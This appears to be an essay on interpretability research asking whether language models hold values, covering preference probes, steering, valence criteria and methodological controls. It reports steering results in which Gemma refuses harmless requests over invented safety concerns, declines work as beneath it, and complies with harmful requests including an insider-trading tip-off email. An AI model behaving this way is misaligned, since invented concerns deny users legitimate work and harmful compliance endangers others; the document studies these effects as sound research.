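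They collected 6,000 tasks, including real users' requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts in which values conflict. From a model's choices between pairs of tasks, they worked out how strongly it prefers each one, a score called the task's utility, $\mu$. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, gives the formula:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

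Here $\Phi$ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the gap is 0, the model chooses each task half the time. If it is 1, the model chooses the preferred task about 84% of the time.

The direction that a probe learns from these utilities is the preference vector. The researchers count a direction as an evaluative representation if it meets three conditions:

- It predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts.
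- Its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of the task changes.
- Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

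A probe that predicts a model's preferences is weak evidence that the model represents things as good or bad, because if a model likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests, one can guess its preferences from the subject. To estimate how well the text alone predicts preferences, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises what a text is about. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted preferences better than this one did.

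But the earlier report found that a probe on Gemma's base model, before post-training made it an assistant, still predicted the assistant's preferences with a correlation of 0.63. The base model may already represent what the character it is writing would like, or it may only represent facts that correlate with what the character would like, just as whether something leads to food correlates with whether a hungry animal wants it.

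### When the preference changes

Gilg and colleagues ran the clearest test of the second condition, and it resembles the case of the poisoner and the pharmacist. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. For each task, they gave the model a finished reply that carried it out and recorded the probe's score at the end of the reply. They did this with the default assistant, and again after a prompt describing an evil character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

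| Probe | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The tasks were equally harmful in both columns, so a direction that tracked only harm should have kept its sign. The text encoder received the same words, including the description of the evil character, and its score kept its sign. Gemma therefore seems to represent how the character it is playing regards a task, not just what the task is.

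The result is less general than the table suggests. The scores reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models, the gap only shrank towards zero. The text encoder's gap also shrank, by more than two thirds. In a related test with true and false statements, an instruction to lie reversed the encoder's scores, so words alone can explain some changes of this kind.

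Milder preferences gave more consistent results in the two models. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.88 when the prompt set two preferences against each other, for instance by telling the model that it loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious, then offering it a mathematics problem about cheese. The researchers also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a subject. The probe picked out the matching task from 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

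### Changing what a model chooses

For the third condition, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens describing the first task and subtracted it from those describing the second. As they varied the strength from negative to positive, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

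Qwen met only the first two conditions. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering hardly changed its choices, although its preferences were easier to read than Gemma's. Removing the vector from Gemma left 98% to 99% of its choices the same, so the vector is at most part of how Gemma chooses.

The vector seems to act before Gemma chooses between the tasks. Steering was most effective in layers 17 to 26. In another experiment, the researchers showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activation from the end of that prompt into the original run. The copied activation could reverse the choice, but mainly in layers 28 to 34. This suggests the model assesses the tasks in the earlier layers and uses the resulting choice in the later ones. If so, the vector is closer to AlphaGo's scores for possible positions, which inform a later choice, than to a score that ends the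 process. The researchers describe this evidence as tentative.

Steering Gemma outside these pairwise choices had wider effects:

- Strong positive steering raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.
- Strong negative steering made it refuse some harmless requests because of invented safety concerns.
- In one test, a finance chief wanted an email that would tip off a friend about an unannounced takeover. Positive steering on the words about the tip-off suppressed the ethical warning that Gemma would otherwise have given.
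- In harmless versions of such requests, negative steering on the matching words made Gemma report ethical problems that did not exist 49% of the time. When the researchers steered on a neutral passage instead, it did so 2% of the time.

The preference vector is a better candidate for part of a value than the refusal direction is, because it affects warnings and choices as well as refusals. But adding it to a harmful task makes Gemma choose that task, so the vector doesn't inherently promote safety. It is more like a scale on which the model scores tasks. If the model values safety, that value lies in whatever makes the model give harmful tasks low scores.

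### One scale for several characters

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the characters Gemma can play share this scale. They had it play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character, and applied the assistant's probe to each.

The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If the probe had only measured what the assistant likes, its predictions should have had about the same correlation with the evil character's preferences, but the correlation was +0.24. For every other character too, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the character's preferences than the assistant's preferences did. Steering with the assistant's vector moved the characters' choices from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

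The probes transferred only partially between characters, and their predictions leaned towards the preferences of the character they were trained on. When the researchers retrained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of describing one in a prompt, transfer between the assistant and the sadist was close to zero in both directions (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05). In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the assistant's probe did transfer to characters created by training. The researchers found no sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters. The characters may share a scale, as different speakers share emotion vectors, but each may rate things differently on it.

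### Liking a task or following the prompt

The preference vector might instead track what the prompt calls for. The prompt for the evil character describes someone who enjoys causing harm, so harmful tasks fit it. The vector would then give those tasks high scores even if nothing in the model represented them as good.

Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Most directly, steering could make the evil character choose a helpful task, against its prompt. If the vector increased compliance with the prompt, adding it should have made the character choose the harmful task, wherever the researchers added it. They also trained the probe on an assistant that had no character prompt to comply with. Finally, a prompt that makes the model love cheese and dislike mathematics does not specify how much each preference should count, yet the probe tracked how the model weighed them.

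The researchers acknowledge that these results do not rule out every explanation based on following instructions or on how much a task stands out. For example, the vector might mark a task as the one to do next. The mark would usually go to harmless tasks for the assistant and to harmful tasks for the evil character. Steering would move the mark to whichever task the researchers chose, even against the character's prompt.

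Another result fits both explanations. The probe scores true statements higher than false ones, but prompting Gemma to play a compulsive liar reverses this. Perhaps an honest character regards truth as good and a liar regards it as bad, and the vector represents that judgment. But the vector could also represent only which statement the character is supposed to make.

When researchers used the vector to steer Gemma in open-ended conversation, negative steering led it to refuse ordinary requests as unsafe, and positive steering led it to decline some work as beneath it. The second result is hard to explain if the vector only marks a request as the thing to do, because more of it should not then lead Gemma to decline. However, there are few examples, and the steering was strong in both cases.

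### What valence would require

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that current experiments have not found functional valence in language models. Functional valence means states that do what pleasant and unpleasant states do in people and animals, whether or not anyone consciously feels them. He accepts that researchers have found internal states that meet some minimal conditions for it, but the same findings could come from preferences, judgements about what is valuable, beliefs about how someone else feels, or role-play.

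One of Williams's main examples is *AI Wellbeing: Measuring and Improving the Functional Pleasure and Pain of AIs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026). As Williams describes it, the researchers gave models transcripts of two conversations, presented as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". Many of the 56 models tested answered consistently enough for the researchers to assign each conversation a utility, and larger models were more consistent. Ratings of happiness from 1 to 7 agreed only moderately with these comparisons (average correlation 0.47 across 42 models).

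The researchers also trained probes on 12 open models. The probes predicted the models' comparisons with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as the utilities (84.6%). But the researchers did not steer along the directions they found, so the results don't show whether the models use that information when they choose. The question also presupposes that a model can be happy, which could prompt it to play a happy character.

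In another test, Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low utilities, although the effect was much stronger in some models than in others. This looks like escape from something unpleasant. Williams's alternative explanation is that a model has learned which topics are inappropriate, and this makes it both end the conversation and report being less happy.

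He has more confidence in the preference vector, because steering along it changes the model's choices. He calls it the strongest evidence so far that a model compares its options on a common scale. But he thinks a common scale is only weak evidence of valence, since a cool-headed chess player can keep track of how a game is going without much pleasure or displeasure.

Language models may have a signal that tracks their progress towards a goal. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen 3 8B that tracks whether the model is on the right track. It distinguished text from before and after the model had satisfied a criterion, with a score above 0.95 on 25 new criteria, where 0.5 would be guessing. The signal evaluates progress towards a goal and not the goal itself, so a harmful plan can also count as being on the right track.

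### Which criteria apply to values

Williams sets out criteria for valence rather than for values. The table lists each criterion with his assessment of the evidence, and adds whether a value would have to meet it.

| Criterion for valence | Evidence in language models | Needed for a value? |
|---|---|---|
| A passing state that is positive or negative, and stronger or weaker | Met | Partly: a value is for or against something, to some degree, but it lasts |
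| A systematic response to situations, without anyone asking about it | Met | Yes |
| Motivation to get more or less of something in the world | Limited | Yes |
| Motivation to prolong or end the state itself | Untested | No |
| A common scale for comparing unlike options | Best evidence is the preference vector | Usually, though some values rule options out |
| "Mineness": the state belongs to whoever is in it | Doubtful for the emotion vectors, open otherwise | Yes |
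| Effects on attention, memory, judgement and sensitivity to losses | Untested | Attention, yes; the others only if valuing requires emotion |

The criterion about changing the state itself separates valence from values most clearly. Someone with a headache may take a painkiller, which ends the pain without curing its cause. Williams proposes giving a model buttons that steer its own activations up or down, to see whether it learns to press the one that improves its state. This would be a reasonable test for something like pain but misleading for values. A nurse worried about a patient wants the patient to recover. If she took a pill to stop worrying and went home, we would doubt that she valued the patient's recovery.

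Attention can be evidence of values because people notice what affects the things they care about. A nurse who values her patients' safety will spot a wrong dose on a chart even when she is reading it for another reason. Pessimism is different because a person can become gloomy and keep the same values. Bad moods make people and animals interpret ambiguous situations more negatively, and Williams suggests testing whether steering does the same to models. A positive result would be evidence of something like a mood.

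*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, holding that models already have functional welfare and that researchers can study it well. It cites a "pain direction" in 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. This would be some evidence of mineness if the direction did not respond in the same way to harm aimed at others. But someone could mind their own setbacks without valuing other people's safety, or the reverse.

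### Preferences, judgements and parts

Some of the alternatives to valence that Williams lists are compatible with the model's having values. If the preference vector represents a preference rather than a pleasant state, that doesn't count against the model's having values on accounts that base valuing on desire. If it represents a judgement that something is good, that would be evidence of values on accounts that base valuing on judgement. On Scheffler's account, a preference or a judgement would be only part of valuing.

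Preferring one task to another is different from valuing an outcome. A nurse may prefer writing up notes to changing dressings, but care far more about her patients' recovery than about her notes. Gilg and colleagues recorded choices that show what a model prefers to do, but not which outcomes it prefers. A more direct test of values would offer the model two equally dull tasks that differ only in whether a patient benefits.

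Role-play is as serious an objection for values as for valence. Williams proposes steering a model towards different characters and checking whether its apparent feelings change. He would take a change as evidence that the feelings are part of a role, since the model's own feelings should stay the same. The preference vector has already failed a similar test, because its scores for harmful tasks reversed when Gemma played the evil character. Yet Gilg and colleagues use the same reversal as evidence that the vector is evaluative. Both conclusions could be right, because the vector may represent what is good or bad from a character's point of view. This leaves open whether that point of view is real or only fictional.

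Beckmann and Butlin think a character could have mental states of its own, in which case we should expect preferences to change when the character does. Williams leans towards the view that the model is role-playing, because a small set of internal representations seems to control which character it plays. He thinks this is more like an actor keeping a part in mind than like a human personality, but admits the argument is far from conclusive. It has the same weakness as the argument from easy removal, because we can't tell how much depends on a control from how small it is.

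Gemma's behavior as the evil character is more informative. It preferred harmful tasks in pairwise comparisons, but it refused every harmful request users made directly until the researchers steered it. Gemma may have refused because it has values of its own that differ from the character's, or refusing may be a habit that persists whatever the character prefers. Adding a small amount of the preference vector raised the evil character's compliance to 95%, compared with 45% for the default assistant at the same strength. So if the refusals are a habit, a strong enough preference overrides it.

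## What steering experiments prove about a trait's normal causal role

Adding the preference vector can make Gemma choose a task it would otherwise turn down. This shows the effect of the intervention, but not how Gemma chooses without it. The difference matters because a model refuses out of concern for patients only if that concern normally produces its refusals.

### Four causal claims

Someone who reports a direction for a trait may be making any of four claims. The table lists each claim, the experiment that tests it, and a similar fact about a car.

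| Claim | Experiment | Similar fact about a car |
|---|---|---|
| Activity along the direction correlates with the behaviour | Read the activations with a probe | The speedometer needle rises as the car speeds up |
| Adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour | Steering | Pushing a parked car makes it roll |
| Removing the direction prevents the behaviour | Ablation | Taking off the wheels stops the car |
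| The unaltered model uses the direction to produce the behaviour | Change the input while holding activity along the direction fixed | In ordinary driving, the engine turns the wheels |

Knowing what tracks a trait, what can produce it and what it depends on is not enough to identify what normally causes it. Nor does showing that a vector can produce a behavior show that the behavior depends on it. Adding the preference vector controls Gemma's choices, but removing it hardly affects them, possibly because Gemma has other ways to represent the same preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports several perpendicular probes that all track these preferences, and does not claim that its vector is unique.

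To test whether an unaltered model uses a direction, researchers can check how much of the input's effect passes through it. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones on the same topics. (These figures are invented.) The researchers run the harmful requests again, but at every layer they set the activation's position along the direction to the value it had for the matching harmless request. If refusals fall to 20%, the direction accounts for

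$$\frac{95 - 20}{95 - 5} = \frac{75}{90} \approx 83\%$$

of the effect. If refusals fall only to 90%, it accounts for about 6%, and the model must mostly refuse by some other route. That could be so even if adding the direction made the model refuse everything.

### States the model never reaches by itself

A model's response to steering is poor evidence of how it normally works if steering puts it in an abnormal state. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that steering almost always does this, at least in a strict sense. A model can receive only a finite number of prompts, and each one produces a particular activation at a given layer and token. These activations are separate points in a continuous space, so adding a vector to one will almost certainly not produce an exact match for another. The proof covers vectors computed as a difference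 in means. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn that conclusions drawn from steering may describe computations that no ordinary prompt could trigger.

The proof covers only exact matches with natural activations, and even a change too small to affect the output would fail to match exactly. It matters more whether the rest of the network processes the new state in the usual way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a tiny network in which it does not. The network sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. Three hidden units each output zero or a positive number, and the network classifies the input as A if their sum is above zero. Each class has two natural inputs. The table shows what happens when the difference in means between the classes is added to the B inputs.

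| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Steering works on both B inputs, but on the first it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would think they had learned how the network recognises A. Adding a refusal direction could likewise produce refusals through a mechanism the model never uses when it processes a harmful request.

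Holding the activation along a direction at its value from another run is a milder intervention than adding a large vector, but it can also produce activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41r$ from the centre, which is outside the disc.

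Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations away from their natural range in real models. They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because the unnatural part of a change may not affect later layers. But an intervention that seems harmless in one context can alter the model's behaviour in another, and nobody can test every context.

Natural activations may also lie near a curved surface, in which case steering in a straight line moves them off it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight-line steering with steering along the curve in four settings, and steering along the curve gave outputs closer to the model's ordinary ones. According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), small shifts can adjust a behaviour selectively, while large ones push activations out of the region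 the model learned in training and degrade its abilities. A large effect from a small shift is therefore better evidence of a trait's normal causal role than the same effect from a large shift. The preference vector controlled Gemma's choices at 6% of the length of a typical activation, which is fairly good evidence by this standard.

### Controls

Any disturbance of a network might change what it writes, so researchers compare the chosen direction with random ones of the same size. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random directions had no systematic effect on how often the model declined to answer. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tried to steer a model towards or away from social events in its stories, a random direction lowered the measure by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the lower strength, the chosen direction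 still raised the measure by 23.7 points compared with the random one, and its reverse lowered it by 17.8.

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction will mostly miss those, so it also differs from a real direction in more than its meaning. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore adds two stricter controls. One picks random directions among the eight along which activations vary most. The other takes the pairs of examples used to find the original direction and randomly swaps which member of each pair counts as showing the trait. This keeps the examples and the method the same, though the resulting direction may still overlap with the original.

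Random directions are an especially weak control for ablation. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that in a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction captures on average only $1/d$ of the squared length of any given vector. With 4,000 dimensions that is 0.025%, so ablating a random direction removes almost nothing, and ablating nearly any direction the model uses will have a larger effect. Comparison with another meaningful direction is a stricter test. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires that the chosen direction favour its own concept over a control concept, that the control concept's direction do the reverse, and that random directions do neither. For instance, researchers could compare a malice vector with one for sarcasm.

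Probes need a different control, because the answer may be recoverable from the text alone. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting 500 concepts in text. Difference in means scored 0.942, where 0.5 is chance, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Researchers can therefore conclude little from a high score until they have compared it with a text-only baseline, as they did for the preference vector.

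Testing on new topics and datasets shows whether a direction depends on quirks of the examples used to find it. The preference probe still worked on topics left out of its training. When the researchers retrained it without each of its five task sources in turn, the cosine similarity between the new direction and the original ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. The lowest value is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the direction depended partly on the choice of tasks.

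The answer format can also make steering results misleading. Researchers often derive steering vectors from multiple-choice questions, and such a vector might favour a particular label rather than a behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an average standardised steering effect of 4.94 with the original answer coding and about zero with the coding reversed. The effect should have stayed the same if steering affected only the behaviour and changed sign if it affected only the label, so an average near zero suggests a mixture of the two.

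A direction can pass these controls without having anything to do with values. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector that makes Gemma 2 9B use analogies, which is no reason to think Gemma values them. Adding the vector raised a score for analogies from 2.74 to 3.53, and subtracting it on prompts that invite analogies lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41. Random vectors of the same length left the model's overall score unchanged.

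### How well steering works

If a model normally produced a behaviour through a direction, we might expect steering along that direction to work about as well as prompting for the behaviour. Wu and colleagues compared the two on the same 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

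| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Single direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing it, so we can't use a strong correlation to predict whether adding a direction will produce the concept. With every steering method, stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions.

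A prompt changes activations through the model's normal processing, and it had a much larger effect than steering with a difference in means. This suggests that the difference in means captures only part of what changes when a model takes up a concept. Another direction might capture more, since the one trained for both tasks did more than twice as well as the difference in means. Broad traits such as refusal may also be easier to steer than the concepts tested, which came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features and many of which concerned particular words.

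But broad traits also vary in how reliably they can be steered. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when subtracting the activation for an answer without the trait from the activation for one with it gave much the same direction across examples, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering direction. Braun concludes that where steering was unreliable, the model probably did not represent the behaviour as a single straight line. Seven ways of wording the training prompts also gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so successful steering with one vector does not show that the model itself uses that direction.

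Some failures have simpler causes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed attempts into four types. In the most common type, the model did not seem to represent the concept at all on the prompts being tested. This type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the kind of concept being steered. Success on a new dataset may also depend more on the dataset than on the vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that a vector worked well in a new setting if that setting was already easy to steer, regardless of how well the vector had worked in its original setting.

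### Vectors for human values

Even vectors that steer a model towards a value equally well may differ in how they affect its other values. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism support each other, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, two values that are $k$ steps apart should have vectors with a similarity of about

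$$\cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

The researchers used seven methods to make a vector for each value. Four of them start from the activations on contrasting answers, as difference in means does. The other three adjust a vector to make the desired answers more likely, without requiring it to resemble any difference between natural activations. The table shows the rank correlation between the vectors' similarities and the theory's predictions in Qwen 3.5 9B. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank all pairs of values in the same order.

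| Method | Starting point | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS (sparse autoencoder features) | Activations | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA (difference in means) | Activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiPO | Desired answers | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | Desired answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Desired answers | 0.03 | −0.06 |

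The two groups of methods were about equally good at making the model choose answers that fit the target value. But only vectors from the first group had much of the predicted effect on other values, strengthening compatible ones and weakening opposed ones. This difference remained when Abootorabi and colleagues paraphrased every question and answer, so wording does not explain it. They suggest that the methods in the second group find shortcuts to the right answer.

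Steering success is therefore poor evidence that a vector captures a value. Reproducing the circle is better evidence that the vector captures what the value means, but not that the model holds the value. Human writing presumably reflects how human values relate to each other, so a model could learn the circle to predict what people will say. The base model, which has no default assistant character, also matches the theory better than the chat model. If the circle reflected the assistant's own values, we would expect post-training to strengthen it. The assistant might still have values organised differently from ours.

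### How much a steerable direction should change our minds

A finding is evidence that a model has a value only if the finding is more likely when the model has that value than when it doesn't. Steerable directions seem common whether or not the model has a corresponding value. Researchers have steered models towards humour, positive sentiment and analogies, and Braun notes that even simple word vectors can encode tense and language.

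Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model's reliable refusal to endanger patients reflects a real value, and a 70% chance that it is a mere regularity. Suppose also that 90% of real values have a steerable direction, and so do 80% of mere regularities. All these figures are illustrative. If researchers find such a direction, the probability of a real value becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.27}{0.83} \approx 33\%$$

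Finding such a direction barely changes the probability that the trait is a real value. A thorough search that found none would lower it more, to about 18%, because on these figures mere regularities lack such a direction twice as often as real values do.

Now suppose there is a test that 60% of real values pass but only 10% of mere regularities do. Passing it gives

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.25} = 72\%$$

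The second test is far more informative, although real values pass it less often, because how informative a test is depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. That ratio is 6 for this test and 1.125 for finding a steerable direction.

Fewer than 80% of regularities may have a direction that works well, since difference in means steered poorly for many of the ordinary concepts that Wu and colleagues tried. But lowering the figure to 60% raises the first result only to 39%. Researchers can also try many layers, token positions and strengths, which makes it easier to find a direction that works for almost anything.

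### Tests that might discriminate better

A better test would look for effects that a value should have but a mere regularity usually lacks. For example, behaviour should change when the reasons for it change. Suppose a model handling a pharmacy's orders declines to substitute one drug for another because the patient is allergic to the substitute. If a laboratory report then shows that the patient is not allergic, the model should make the substitution, but a report of similar length about the patient's blood group should make no difference. Researchers could hold the activity along the direction at its value from before the allergy report and see whether this stops the model from responding to the correction.

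Another test is whether a model makes consistent trade-offs. If it values patients' safety, it should give that safety a fairly stable weight in different situations. Researchers could measure how many minutes of delay the model accepts to lower the risk of an injury by one percentage point, first when it schedules operations and then when it dispatches ambulances. The two answers should be similar after adjusting for how much a delay matters in each setting. If adding a direction doubles the acceptable delay in one setting, it should roughly double it in the other. Researchers would have no reason to expect these results if the model had a separate habit for each kind of task.

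Values should also affect plans before any harmful step comes up. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new database, and one order of steps would leave the allergy field blank for an hour. A model that values safety should choose another order or warn the staff first, without being reminded. If removing a direction only during planning made the model overlook the problem, the direction would be doing more than triggering refusals.

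*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) partly provides such tests. The researchers trained probes for ten values, including curiosity and courage, on abstract descriptions of each value. In six models, the probes also detected the values in stories and in reasoning about decisions. For example, a probe for curiosity might respond to a story about children deciphering an old diary, even if the story never uses the word "curiosity". Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' decisions but not their judgements of whether an abstract description was about the value, as we would expect if steering changed how much weight the models gave curiosity without changing their concept of it. But steering also changed whether the models judged a particular event to be related to curiosity, and a person can come to care more about curiosity without seeing more of it in the same story.

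A mere regularity could pass any of these tests if the model had learned from human text how a caring person revises a decision, weighs a delay or plans ahead. If 30% of regularities passed instead of 10%, passing would raise the probability only to 46%. Researchers could reduce the share of regularities that pass by using situations unlike any in the training data and tasks that don't mention patients, safety or ethics.
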